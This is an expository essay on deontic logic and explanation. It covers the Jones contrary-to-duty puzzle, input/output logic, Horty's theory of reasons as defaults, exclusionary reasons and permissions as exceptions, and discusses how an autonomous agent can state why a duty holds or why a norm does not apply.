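# Explicit reasons for duties and for the inapplicability of norms in an autonomous agent's reasoning

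## Two questions an agent must answer about its duties

A deontic explanation gives the reason why someone has, or does not have, a particular duty or permission. People ask officials, employers and doctors for such explanations, and they now have reason to ask software for them, because programs that drive cars or manage personal data also have to follow rules. Since 2022, logicians have been developing methods that let a program explain its duties and permissions using the same rules and facts that determine what it ought to do.

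*Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2022) introduces the example of a driver who pulls out to the left to pass a lorry in a country where traffic keeps right. If a passenger asks why he may do that, he can reply that the traffic code allows overtaking on the left. This is true, but the same code requires him to keep right, and he hasn't explained why he can set that rule aside. Van Berkel and Straßer argue that the passenger also needs to know how the two rules relate, which is that overtaking is an exception and the duty to keep right does not apply while it lasts. The driver therefore has two questions to answer: why he is permitted to overtake on the left, and why the duty to keep right does not apply at that moment.

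*Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (2024) argues that deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies duties and permissions, has focused almost entirely on which obligations follow from a set of rules and has hardly addressed why they follow. This gap matters in practice for automated systems. In *What should I do and why?*, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2023) note that people affected by a system's decision can demand an account of how the system reached it, or a justification of the decision itself, and that this demand is stronger when the decision is a legal one or rests on social or ethical norms.

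### Norms, obligations, facts and constraints

A norm is a conditional rule. Traffic regulations are norms, and the list of examples that opens *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes military orders, parental recommendations, religious commandments and the codes of conduct that people set for themselves. Logicians write a norm as a pair (a, b) and read it as "given a, it is obligatory that b". They write a norm with no condition as (⊤, b), where ⊤ is always true. The sign ¬ means "not".

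An obligation is what a norm yields in a given case. The norm "If it is dark, drive with your lights on" stays in the traffic code at noon, but no driver is obliged to switch the lights on then. The difference also matters for the logic, because a norm is closer to a command than to a statement that is true or false. Obeying, ignoring or repealing a norm does not refute it.

Facts describe the situation (it is dark, the car is moving). A constraint is a formula that the agent's obligations, taken together, must be consistent with. For example, the constraint that a car cannot be in two lanes at once would rule out any set of duties that puts the car in both lanes, without itself imposing a duty on the driver. Facts, norms and constraints together form the agent's knowledge base.

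Detachment is the step from a norm and its satisfied condition to the obligation. A driver uses the norm about lights and the fact that it is dark to detach the obligation to have the lights on. Van Berkel and Straßer describe how facts trigger norms, the triggered norms yield obligations, and the constraints keep the result consistent. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent (2025), in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, point out that without detachment an agent would have only conditional duties and would never arrive at one she could act on.

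Reasoning of this kind is defeasible, which means that a new fact can require an agent to withdraw a conclusion. In classical logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows after more are added. The driver on an empty road concludes that he must keep right, which is correct given what he knows. When he comes up behind the lorry and starts to overtake, he has to withdraw that conclusion, although none of his earlier premises has turned out to be false. Van Berkel and Sabatini (2026), in *Proof-Search for Normative and Doxastic Reasoning and Its Use in Logical Argumentation*, explain that many of an agent's inferences can only be provisional because it has to plan, decide and comply on information that is incomplete, uncertain and often inconsistent.

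Defeasibility also makes the driver's second question unavoidable. Good reasons would settle the matter if conclusions were permanent, but because they are provisional, someone can accept every reason the driver gives and still wonder whether another rule defeats them.

In the example, the driver's right to overtake is a permission, but a pair (a, b) expresses a duty. Van Berkel and Straßer say their model of explanation does not yet cover norms that grant permissions, so the standard test case involves only duties.

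### Jones and her neighbours

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the test case in 1963, and it has since become the first benchmark for almost any new deontic logic. In van Berkel and Straßer's version, h stands for "Jones goes to help her neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them she is coming".

- Jones ought to go and help her neighbours: (⊤, h).
- If she goes, she ought to tell them she is coming: (h, t).
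- If she does not go, she ought not to tell them she is coming: (¬h, ¬t).
- She does not go: ¬h.

What should Jones do about telling? Nearly everyone answers that she should not tell them, since there is no help on the way. Her duty not to tell is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force when another obligation is violated. (This is also where she differs from the driver, who violates nothing when he overtakes.)

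Computing the answer is difficult because there are two natural ways to detach an obligation. In factual detachment, a fact triggers the norm. Jones does not go, so (¬h, ¬t) yields the obligation not to tell. In deontic detachment, an obligation triggers the norm. Jones ought to go, by (⊤, h), and if she goes she ought to tell, by (h, t), so she ought to tell. Both steps seem reasonable. If a friend ought to come to dinner and ought to bring wine if she comes, most people would readily agree that she ought to bring wine. But a program that uses both steps without restriction will conclude that Jones ought to tell her neighbours and that she ought not to.

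Older formalisms run into the same problem by another route. So-called standard deontic logic puts an operator O, "it is obligatory that", in front of ordinary sentences. Two of its principles matter here:

- from O(a → b) and Oa, infer Ob;
- Oa and O¬a are never both true.

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, go through the obvious translations of a variant about a man who should not eat fast food. Applied to Jones, their most literal translation is Oh, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t and ¬h. The first two formulas imply Ot and the last two imply O¬t. The logic does not allow both, so the translation makes the story contradictory.

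Moving the O in the norm about not going, so that it reads O(¬h → ¬t), removes the contradiction. But the norm then adds nothing, because Oh already implies it. In any situation where Jones does go, a sentence that begins "if she does not go" is trivially true. By the same reasoning, Oh also implies O(¬h → t), which is the opposite of what Jones was told. If we instead leave that norm as it was and write the norm about telling as h → Ot, the fact that she stays at home trivially implies it. Every version is either inconsistent or redundant, yet in English the four sentences are consistent and none follows from the rest.

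Pigozzi and van der Torre also discuss cleverer translations that avoid both defects but have other drawbacks. They report that some researchers think the puzzle has been studied exhaustively. They find it most striking that standard deontic logic does not represent norms at all, only the obligations that norms produce. This matters for explanation because a program built on that logic could hold the formula Ot without any record of the rule that put it there.

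Ciabattoni and colleagues show that the Jones example has the same structure as a case in European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. If it has processed them lawfully, it must keep them, for example because a contract with the customer requires it. Some of the data have been processed unlawfully. Lawful processing corresponds to helping in the Jones example, and keeping the data corresponds to telling, so a system that applies detachment without restriction would conclude that the company must both keep and erase those data.

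The story also shows that the case for a duty is defeasible. While there is no information on whether Jones will go, (⊤, h) and (h, t) make a good case for telling, but that case must be withdrawn once ¬h is known. Jones can then ask the full question, "Why ought I not to tell them, despite my duty to tell them I am coming?" Part of the answer is that she is staying at home and people who stay at home ought not to tell. This supports not telling but doesn't remove the case for telling, so the answer must also explain that (⊤, h), on which that case depends, may no longer serve as a reason once her duties have to fit with her staying at home.

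### What makes a reason explicit

Any program can print a sentence that begins with "because". The methods at issue here make reasons explicit in a stronger sense: the reasons are objects that the program handles while it works out the duty, and it does not compose them afterwards as a gloss on a finished result. Leaving out some notation, the argument for Jones's duty is

¬h, (¬h, ¬t) ⇒ ¬t

with the reasons to the left of the arrow and the conclusion to the right. The norm appears in the argument as an item in its own right. A program can therefore look up which other arguments rely on it, or remove it and test whether the conclusion still follows. Van Berkel and Sabatini have worked out procedures for the test. Given a proposed argument, a procedure takes its norms apart one at a time until only ordinary propositional inferences are left, and it always comes to an end. If Jones's argument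 cited (h, t) in place of (¬h, ¬t), the check would fail.

The calculus treats the second question the same way. "The norm (a, b) does not apply here" becomes a formula, ¬(a, b), which can stand to the right of the arrow and, like any other conclusion, needs reasons on the left. According to van Berkel and Straßer, this distinguishes their calculus from other rule-based systems for the same logic. Earlier methods could determine that a norm had to be disregarded, but offered no formal way to express which facts or other norms were responsible.

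In the slides of a talk, *Deontic Explanations* (2022), Leon van der Torre of the University of Luxembourg gave all four sentences of the Jones story to GPT-3, a language model long since superseded. The model correctly answered that Jones ought not to tell, but gave as the reason that telling would be dishonest. When he asked why, the model wrote that Jones perhaps did not think helping was his responsibility, lacked the resources, or simply did not want to. These are plausible reasons for a person to stay at home, but none of them is in the story. A few prompts in a slide deck do not measure what language models can do, and today's models would do far better on them. Still, the example shows that a model can get a duty right without giving the reasons from which the duty follows.

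A reason from outside the norms can still be a good one. Given only that Jones ought to go and ought to tell if he goes, GPT-3 produced the explanation that this is the neighbourly thing to do, which van der Torre labels the purpose of the norm. Purposes are a normal part of explanation. For example, bicycles may not enter the park because they count as vehicles and the park is closed to vehicles. If someone asks for a further reason, the answer is road safety. But a program can check a purpose against its knowledge base only if somebody has put the purpose there.

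Van Berkel and Straßer point out that an explicit derivation does not automatically explain its conclusion. In an older proof system for norms, one can prove step by step that Jones ought to help and tell. A reader who follows the proof may still not see why she ought to, because the steps manipulate pairs of formulas and do not present facts and norms as reasons for a duty.

An agent's explicit reasons have to come from the machinery that constrains its actions. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) starts from a "normative supervisor", a separate module that applies norms to an agent trained by reward and punishment. The supervisor blocks forbidden actions or penalizes the agent for violating a norm. The narrator builds its explanations on the supervisor's existing reasoning engine.

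### Where the question arose

The subject draws on three lines of research, the oldest of which is deontic logic. Its modern form dates from Georg Henrik von Wright's modal systems of 1951. For decades, deontic logic relied mainly on a set of possible worlds, some more ideal than others, and defined a duty as whatever holds in the best ones. A rival approach, which *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) calls norm-based, starts from an explicit list of norms and determines which of them apply to a given input. The best-known example is input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) recounts that this logic represents conditional norms as pairs of formulas, which is the source of the notation (a, b).

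Formal argumentation supplied a way to handle conflict. In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 framework, one lists arguments, records which attack which, and works out which sets of them can be accepted together. Van Berkel and Straßer's 2022 paper combined this approach with input/output logic. The third line of research is explainable AI, which aims to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to the people they affect. Van Berkel and Straßer's 2024 paper appeared at a workshop on argumentation for explainable AI.

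Ciabattoni and colleagues build their explanations on the possible-worlds tradition rather than on lists of norms and attacks. They object that argumentation gives normative concepts no truth-functional semantics, and say that the best way to show that an obligation does not hold is often a counter-model, a possible situation in which all the premises are true and the obligation is absent. Van der Torre sees advantages in both approaches. Systems of explicit norms handle exceptions more easily, often compute faster and suit the law, where the rules are already written down, while modal logics tend to be more expressive and sometimes give the more natural explanation. Explicit norms have a clear advantage for the driver's second question, because it is hard to explain why a rule does not apply in a language in which the rule cannot be expressed.

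Both camps work together in LoDEx ("Logical Methods for Deontic Explanations"), a project that joins TU Wien under Agata Ciabattoni, Ruhr University Bochum under Straßer and the University of Luxembourg under van der Torre. The Austrian Science Fund lists it as running from January 2024 to December 2026, with €425,523 for the Vienna part. Its questions come from law and medical ethics, such as why a court should entrust a child to its father rather than its mother in a given context, or whether doctors should force a life-saving blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness. According to the project description, earlier formal theories delivered justifications but not explanations fitted to the person who asks. LoDEx set out to supply such explanations through argumentation and dialogue, and to build software for testing the methods on real cases. The project's 2026 publications include the proof-search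 procedures and the normative narrator, along with work on judicial reasoning, mental privacy and automated provers for the possible-worlds logics.

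## What a reason is and how a norm can fail to apply

A normative reason counts for or against an act, unlike a reason that only explains why somebody acted. If a man eats chips because he is hungry, his hunger explains why he ate them but does not settle whether he ought to have. If Karl ought to call his grandmother, the facts that she is very ill and that he has not called for a while explain why he ought to call. *The Explanation View*, a chapter in a book on normative reasons, uses both examples to introduce theories that define reasons by their role in explaining duties.

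The philosopher John Broome, probably the best-known defender of such a theory, defines two sorts of reason. A pro toto reason is an explanation of why someone ought to do something. A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act in a weighing explanation, where the considerations on one side outweigh those on the other. Suppose a parent fetches the children from school in winter and finds that they have taken another child's scarf by mistake. The cold is a reason to go back and the late dinner is a reason not to. The parent ought to go back, but the late dinner is still a reason, though an outweighed one. Broome needs the second definition because he holds that only facts explain and only facts have explanations. The parent has no duty to go straight home, so nothing can explain why they ought to, and the late dinner cannot be a pro toto reason for doing so.

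Some facts bear on whether a duty holds without being reasons for it. A promise binds only if nobody extorted it, but the absence of duress is a background condition, not a reason to keep the promise. Evidence that a duty holds can also fail to be a reason for it. Broome imagines a newspaper so reliable that its article calling on a minister to resign is conclusive evidence that she ought to. The article isn't a reason for her to resign, because it doesn't explain why she ought to.

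The newspaper example also shows the difference between explaining a duty, which means saying what makes it a duty, and justifying the claim that there is one, which means giving someone grounds for accepting it. A reader of the article has excellent grounds for accepting the claim but no explanation of the duty. Pekka Väyrynen draws a related distinction in *Varieties of Normative Explanation*. Someone who asks why Kim was wrong to arrive late normally wants the reason it was wrong, such as her promise to be on time, and not a psychological account of why the speaker judges her so. Väyrynen also separates the act of explaining, which has to suit what the listener knows and cares about, from the explanation itself, which can be correct even if nobody has thought of it. An agent that reports its reasons performs an act of explaining, so it can give a correct explanation that doesn't help its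 listener understand.

Väyrynen points out that normative theories try to explain both general facts, such as that lying is wrong, and particular ones, such as that this lie was wrong. A program that starts from a list of norms mostly explains particular facts. It can trace Jones's duty not to tell her neighbours to the norm (¬h, ¬t), but it has to take that norm as given unless someone has supplied a reason for it.

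### Defeating a reason

A reason can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) state a principle common to the two leading formal theories of reasons: if X supports Y and X holds, one should accept Y unless something defeats the reason.

The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeat. Suppose an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red, but a reliable friend says that it is not. Her statement is a rebutting defeater, a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion. Suppose instead you learn that you have taken a drug that makes everything look red. The object's red look is then no longer evidence of its colour, though you have no reason to think it is some other colour. The drug is an undercutting defeater, which removes the original reason from consideration. The argument for ¬(a, b) in the deontic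 argument calculus plays the undercutting role for norms.

A defeater can itself be defeated. If you have also taken an antidote to the drug, the fact that the object looks red counts as a reason again. New information can also weaken a reason without removing it. If two people see a bird from a distance and disagree about what it is, learning that one has poor eyesight may be enough to favour the other's view.

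The legal philosopher Joseph Raz identified the practical counterpart of undercutting, which he called an exclusionary reason. In his example, Colin must decide whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy an excellent education, but the fees are high, and Colin worries that the choice would undermine his support for public education. He has also promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's schooling. Unlike the quality of the education, which is a reason to choose the school, the promise is a second-order reason, a reason to disregard certain other reasons, including Colin's worry about public education.

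### How a norm fails to settle a case

In the simplest case, a norm fails to apply because its condition does not hold. A duty to drive with lights on when it is dark, for example, does not apply at noon. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a dissertation on agents that learn under norms, calls such a norm "non-activated" and distinguishes it from a defeated norm. A norm is non-activated whenever the agent's knowledge base does not imply its condition, so the duty is also non-activated when the agent does not know whether it is dark. A good explanation would distinguish a false condition from an unknown one, because the sensible response to an unknown condition is to find out whether it holds.

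Sometimes a norm's condition holds but a stronger norm overrides it. Nair and Horty describe someone who has arranged to meet Emma for lunch and on the way finds a friend drowning in a canal. The duty to rescue the friend outweighs the duty to keep the appointment, but the appointment still matters, and the person owes Emma at least a message.

Exceptions are usually easier to resolve. A general norm covers some cases that its makers would have treated differently, and a more specific norm deals with those. The standard example comes from reasoning about facts. Birds fly, but penguins are birds that do not, and the information about penguins takes precedence because it is more specific. The driver who overtakes on the left relies on the same kind of exception, but the traffic code permits him to overtake rather than commanding him to. The legal theorists Alf Ross and Norberto Bobbio held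 that permissions in law are exceptions to obligations that impose the opposite. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) builds this idea into a rule system in which permissive norms override, or at least block, conclusions about what is obligatory.

Exclusion is different again, because a reason can be excluded without being outweighed. Colin's concern for public education may weigh more with him than the good teaching does, but he has promised not to take it into account. An agent that confused exclusion with outweighing would report that a consideration was too weak when in fact it was inadmissible.

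Another question is whether a norm still applies to someone who has violated it and can no longer fulfil it. For example, Jones cannot act on (⊤, h) once the day is over and she has stayed at home.

There is a formal case for saying that it does not. Van Berkel, Straßer and Zhou (2024), in *Towards an Argumentative Unification of Default Reasoning*, give a calculus for beliefs in which one can derive that a rule is inapplicable. In their example w stands for "it is winter" and o for "the window is open", and the rule (w, ¬o) makes winter a reason to believe that the window is shut. If the reasoner finds the window open, the calculus yields

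w, o ⇒ ¬(w, ¬o)

and no other argument can attack this one, because it uses nothing but facts. Jones's case looks the same. Her staying at home contradicts what (⊤, h) requires, just as the open window contradicts what winter led one to expect.

But the open window shows only that the expectation was wrong this time, whereas Jones does wrong by staying at home and may owe her neighbours an apology. She would owe them nothing if the norm had never covered her, or if they had released her from it. (Broome treats a release as cancelling the reason to keep a promise, so that no reason is left over.) Her duty not to tell also makes sense only as second best to a duty that still applies. And a supervisor that penalizes an agent for breaking a norm has to treat that norm as in force, since otherwise there would be nothing to penalize.

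A violated norm is inapplicable only in the narrower sense that the calculus gives to ¬(a, b), which means that the norm may not serve as a reason in working out what to do now. This differs from the ordinary sense, in which the norm about lights is inapplicable at noon. An agent that has broken a duty and reports "this duty does not apply" would therefore mislead almost anyone. It should report the violation and add that the duty can no longer guide its next step.

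Even the narrower sense depends on the words "can no longer". If it is still morning and Jones can go, ¬h is only a prediction about her own choice. If she entered it in the knowledge base as a settled fact, she could escape a duty by deciding to break it.

### Horty's theory of reasons as defaults

In his book *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2012), the philosopher John Horty worked out how such reasons interact. He started from default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter had devised for rules with exceptions. A default is a rule such as "birds fly", which supports its conclusion in the absence of anything to the contrary. Horty takes a reason to be the condition of a default that applies. For example, the fact that Tweety is a bird is a reason to believe that he flies because there is a default that birds fly. Pollock used the word "reason" for the rule as well as for its condition.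 The deontic argument calculus follows Pollock's usage, since facts and norms both stand to the left of its arrow.

The definitions below follow Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, with defaults written as pairs (a, b) to match the notation for norms. A theory consists of a set W of facts, a set D of defaults and an ordering <, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ is the stronger default. A scenario S is any subset of D. It represents a provisional choice of the defaults to rely on. Relative to S, a default is

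- triggered, if W and the conclusions of the defaults in S together imply its condition;
- conflicted, if W and those conclusions together imply the negation of its conclusion;
- defeated, if some triggered default is stronger and has a conclusion that contradicts its own.

A default is binding in a set of defaults S if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. S is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in S. Someone who relies on the defaults in a stable set and then checks which defaults are binding will therefore arrive at the same set.

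Stability is almost enough to pick out the right scenarios, but a stable scenario can contain a default that supports itself, such as (a, a), "given a, conclude a". If S contains this default, a follows and triggers the default, so S is stable even though no fact supports a. Horty therefore also requires the scenario to be grounded, meaning that each condition traces back to the facts. He calls a scenario proper if it is both stable and grounded. An extension is the set of everything that follows from W and the conclusions of a proper scenario.

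To handle undercutting, Horty adds formulas of the form Out(δ), which mean that δ is excluded. If W and the conclusions of S imply Out(δ), then δ cannot be triggered in S, even if its condition holds. Pollock had treated undercutting as a separate form of defeat. With only this change, Horty keeps a single form and lets some defaults have conclusions about other defaults.

### Orders from a captain, a major and a colonel

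Take a soldier whose captain orders her to do p and whose major orders her not to. Let a and b stand for the facts that the two orders were given. Then δ₁ = (a, p), δ₂ = (b, ¬p), and δ₁ < δ₂ because a major outranks a captain. There are four scenarios to check.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none |
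| {δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none |

Only {δ₂} has the same entry in the first and last columns, so the soldier ought not to do p.

Now a colonel, who outranks them both, orders her to ignore the major. This adds the fact c and the default δ₃ = (c, Out(δ₂)), with δ₂ < δ₃. The proper scenario becomes {δ₁, δ₃}. Its conclusions include Out(δ₂), so the major's order is no longer triggered and therefore cannot defeat the captain's. The soldier ought to do p after all, and her reason is the captain's order. The colonel's order explains why she disregards the major, but it is not a reason to do p.

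The example bears on a dispute about what exclusion is. Several philosophers have thought of it as an extreme case of weakening, and Stephen Perry described an exclusionary reason as the special case in which other reasons get zero weight. Horty once treated a default as excluded when its priority falls below some threshold. On that view, anything weaker than an excluded default is also excluded, so excluding the major's order would also exclude the captain's. This seems wrong for the officers but right for mathematicians. Suppose one mathematician claims to have proved p, a more reliable one claims to have proved ¬p, and a third, the most reliable, says that the second is too unreliable to trust. Then nobody should trust the first either. The two stories have the same formal structure, so priorities alone cannot distinguish them. Horty gets the verdict on the mathematicians by adding to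 W the premise that if δ is out and δ′ is weaker than δ, then δ′ is out too.

Under the definitions, a weaker reason can exclude a stronger one, because exclusion takes no account of strength. A captain can therefore successfully order a soldier to ignore a major. Pollock ruled this out by requiring an undercutter to be at least as strong as its target. Horty disagrees with that requirement, although he accepts that captains should not be able to do this. He tentatively suggests building protection into the conclusion of the major's order, which becomes "do p, and this order is not out".

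The remedy does not quite work as stated. A scenario containing only the captain's order is still stable, because excluding the major's order also removes the clause meant to protect it. The problem disappears if the protection is a separate default, stronger than the captain's order, because that default stays triggered when the major's order is excluded and so defeats the captain's order.

### Ties and known facts

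Two officers of equal rank who give contradictory orders produce two proper scenarios, one for each order. Nair and Horty give a similar example, in which someone has inadvertently promised a private dinner on the same evening to each of two identical twins. In a review of Horty's book, Thomason (2012) describes two main ways to derive duties from such a tie. The first counts as a duty whatever holds in at least one extension, so the person ought to dine with each twin but cannot do both. The second counts only what holds in every extension, which gives a consistent set of duties but no duty to dine with either twin in particular. Thomason doubts that either option suits an agent that has to act, because a plan needs to be specific, and what several good plans have in common may not itself be a plan.

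Some theories have no proper scenario. Suppose the defaults are (⊤, *a*) and (*a*, ¬*a*), and the second is stronger. Accepting *a* triggers a stronger reason against it, but rejecting *a* removes that reason. A drafter who wrote two such norms would have made a mistake, and a program could at least identify the pair.

The theory gives the right answer about what Jones should tell her neighbours. Because ¬h is a fact, (⊤, h) is conflicted in every scenario, (h, t) is never triggered, and (¬h, ¬t) binds. But the theory then gives a violated norm the same status as an order set aside for another of equal rank. Another problem is that an extension contains the facts, so if every member counts as an ought, Jones ought to stay at home. To avoid this, a formal system has to track which formulas are facts and which are obligations. This is one purpose of the labels in the deontic argument calculus.

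### Does a ranking capture weight?

Horty's ordering records only which of two reasons is stronger, not by how much, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The most serious objection to this concerns reasons that add up. Nair and Horty describe a man invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not make the trip to see only his aunt Olive or only his aunt Petunia, but he would gladly go to see both. The inconvenience is stronger than either reason for going, so each of them is defeated and the theory implies that he should stay at home. Weights would avoid this problem, because the two reasons for going would together weigh more than the inconvenience.

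One can reply that he has a further reason, the prospect of seeing both aunts at once, which has its own place in the ranking above the inconvenience. This gives the right answer, but it makes the combined reason look unrelated to the two that compose it. It also makes the ranking long, since ten reasons on one side form 1,023 non-empty combinations, and in principle each needs its own place.

Adding weights isn't a general solution either. In Nair and Horty's medical example, two symptoms each suggest a different disease that calls for the same drug, but together they suggest a third disease, for which the drug is wrong. Two reasons for the treatment have combined into a reason against it. Weights also imply that any two reasons can be compared, which is hard to believe in the case of Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. As of 2014,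 Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of how the strength of a combined reason depends on its parts.

The reply seems good enough for a short, carefully drafted code, because its drafters can write down the few combinations that matter. It is much weaker for open-ended choices with many small considerations on each side. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses these choices. It formalizes a balancing mechanism that the philosopher Chris Tucker developed for ethics, and uses it to explain when several options are permissible and how to choose among them. It also sketches an application to child custody, where judges have discretion, without claiming that Tucker's ethical theory holds for the law.

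### Permissions as exceptions

The driver's case does not fit Horty's definition of defeat, which requires two defaults with contradictory conclusions. Suppose the duty to keep right is δ₁ = (⊤, r), and let l mean that there is a lorry ahead which the driver may pass. A stronger default (l, ¬r) would defeat δ₁, but it would also oblige him to overtake every such lorry. The default (l, Out(δ₁)) instead removes the duty to keep right without imposing another, so he is free to pass or to stay where he is. However, it does not produce the permission to pass that the traffic code gives him. He can conclude only that nothing obliges him to keep right.

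Logicians have therefore tried to represent the permission directly. Early input/output logic treated a whole code as inconsistent if it contained an explicit permission that was inconsistent with its obligations taken together. *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) instead gives permissions priority. It applies contraction, an operation from the theory of belief change, to the obligations. Contraction withdraws a statement from a set while giving up as little else as possible.

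*A logic for default deontic reasoning* writes the exception into the duty, in the form "one ought not to do this, provided that such-and-such is not the case", and has a rule for inferring a positive permission from a duty in this form. It also covers unwritten permissions. An act is dynamically permitted if prohibiting it would block the exercise of a permission that is explicit in the code. For example, the logic derives a permission to print certain cartoons from an explicit permission to express oneself freely and a norm linking a ban on those cartoons to a ban on free expression. This gives an agent something to cite when the code has no clause about the act.

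In much of deontic logic, "permitted" means "not forbidden". Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) formalize a different view, from the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, in which one cannot define permission through obligation or prohibition. A permission is always an exception to a prohibition or to a duty not to do something, and the act it allows is always less desirable than refraining. On this view, the answer "it is permitted" should also include the norm that the permission makes an exception to and the fact that refraining would have been better.

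*Navigating Permission and Exceptions* (Dik and Pichler, 2025) adds quantifiers ("all" and "some"). Exceptions usually concern particular people or things, as when vehicles may not enter the park but ambulances may. A logic whose smallest units are whole sentences cannot relate "ambulances" to "vehicles". The paper's logic represents permissions as exceptions and also handles contrary-to-duty cases like Jones's.

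The difficulty is how quantifiers and permission interact. Each of ten drivers may take the last parking space, but it does not follow that all ten may take it together. Barcan formulas, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, allow exchanges of this general kind between quantifiers and permission, and rules that look harmless can easily make these formulas derivable. To prevent this, Dik and Pichler restrict some intuitive proof rules and use a semantics in which different situations can contain different individuals. Their logic still allows the inference from a permitted act to whatever that act entails. They also prove that their proof system is sound, meaning that it derives only formulas valid in this semantics.

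### Where the ranking comes from

If a norm loses to a stronger one, the person affected can ask why the other norm is stronger. It may be more specific, or it may have more authority. National laws typically override state laws, for example, and direct orders override standing ones. An agent can also argue about priorities. Horty allows statements such as δ₁ < δ₂ to be the conclusions of defaults. These defaults can themselves conflict and be ranked, so the agent derives the ordering through the same reasoning that the ordering guides.

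When two norms have the same source and neither is more specific, values can still provide a basis for ranking them. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon proposed that the strength of an argument depends on the social values it advances. In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek state the resulting rule that an attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks the value behind that argument above the value behind the attacking one. An audience is a group with a particular ordering of values.

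Suppose one norm requires a company to erase a customer's data to protect privacy, and another requires it to keep the data to fulfill a contract. The arguments based on these norms attack each other. For an audience that ranks privacy higher, only the attack by the argument for erasure succeeds, so the company should erase the data. For an audience that ranks the contract higher, the company should keep the data. If an audience has no preference, both attacks succeed and the tie remains. The explanation now has an extra step, "because privacy matters more here than the contract", which the customer can understand and dispute.

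Disputing an ordering of values requires arguments about the ordering itself. Modgil and Bench-Capon allow such arguments in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* and show that the combined system can be rewritten as an ordinary framework of the kind Dung introduced. *Reasoning with Values in Norm-based Argumentation*, a 2026 paper by van Berkel and Dik for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, adds values to arguments built from norms. Law is a natural setting for this because courts often have to choose between norms that serve different values, and the losing party is entitled to ask why its value was ranked lower.

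## How obligations are derived from norms and facts

Input/output logic describes how an agent derives obligations from norms and facts, which it must be able to do before it can rank its norms or make exceptions to them. Makinson and van der Torre (2000) developed it in *Input/Output Logics* as a general theory of processes that resemble inference, except that inputs do not usually reappear as outputs and the process cannot run in reverse. Examples include conditional obligations, goals, preferences and beliefs. For duties, the inputs are facts, which trigger norms, and the outputs are obligations. This requires only the elementary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨).

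### Why a norm is a pair

Makinson and van der Torre (2003) complain in *What is Input/Output Logic?* that formal work in deontic logic mostly ignores the fact that norms are neither true nor false. Logicians apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms, although logic defines these words in terms of truth. For example, "p and q" is true when both parts are true. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen noticed the difficulty in the 1930s, but the first serious attempt by a logician to deal with it seems to date from 1963.

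Makinson and van der Torre keep norms out of the language of formulas. They write a norm as a pair (a, b), where a and b are ordinary formulas, true or false in a given situation. The pair is not a formula, so it can't be negated or joined to another pair with "and". They use logic only to derive the consequences of the facts before applying the norms, and the consequences of the resulting obligations afterwards. They call logic in this role a "secretarial assistant" to the norms.

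A pair also blocks an inference that an ordinary if-then sentence allows. If the lights are on whenever it is night, then it is not night when the lights are off. Reversing the norm "at night, have your lights on" in the same way would give "if your lights are off, it ought not to be night", which no driver could obey. Input/output logic doesn't allow this reversal. The proof is an exercise in the teaching handout *Input/output logic* (Parent, van der Torre and Sun, 2015).

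Pigozzi and van der Torre treat the sentence "Jones ought to tell them" as true, relative to some norms and facts, exactly when t is in the output. An agent's report about its duties can therefore be true or false, even though the norms behind it are neither.

### From facts to obligations

Let F be the set of facts and N the set of norms, and write Cn(F) for everything that follows from F in classical logic. The simplest operation starts by working out Cn(F). It then collects the conclusion b of every norm (a, b) whose condition a is in Cn(F), and finally adds whatever follows from the collected conclusions. In symbols,

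out₁(N, F) = Cn(N(Cn(F)))

where N(X) is the set of conclusions of those norms whose conditions are in X.

In a small traffic code, drivers must have their lights on at night, (n, l), and in mist, (m, l), and must drive slowly at night or in mist, (n ∨ m, s). If the only fact is n, then n ∨ m follows from it, so the first and third norms are triggered. The output contains l and s, and also l ∧ s, which follows from them. It does not contain n, because no norm makes n obligatory.

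The same code illustrates why Makinson and van der Torre call this operation "simple-minded". Suppose a car's sensor registers poor visibility but cannot tell darkness from mist, so the only fact is n ∨ m. This fact triggers the norm about speed but neither norm about lights, since neither n nor m follows from n ∨ m, even though the driver should have the lights on in either case.

Basic output, out₂, adds this reasoning by cases. It derives the obligations under every complete description of the situation that fits the facts, and keeps those that appear under all of them. A complete description settles whether each sentence of the language is true or false. Each consistent description that fits n ∨ m contains n or m, so l appears under every one. Pigozzi and van der Torre concede that the definition can seem merely technical, because people don't reason by surveying complete descriptions.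 They reply that a logic for reasoning by cases has to represent the cases somewhere.

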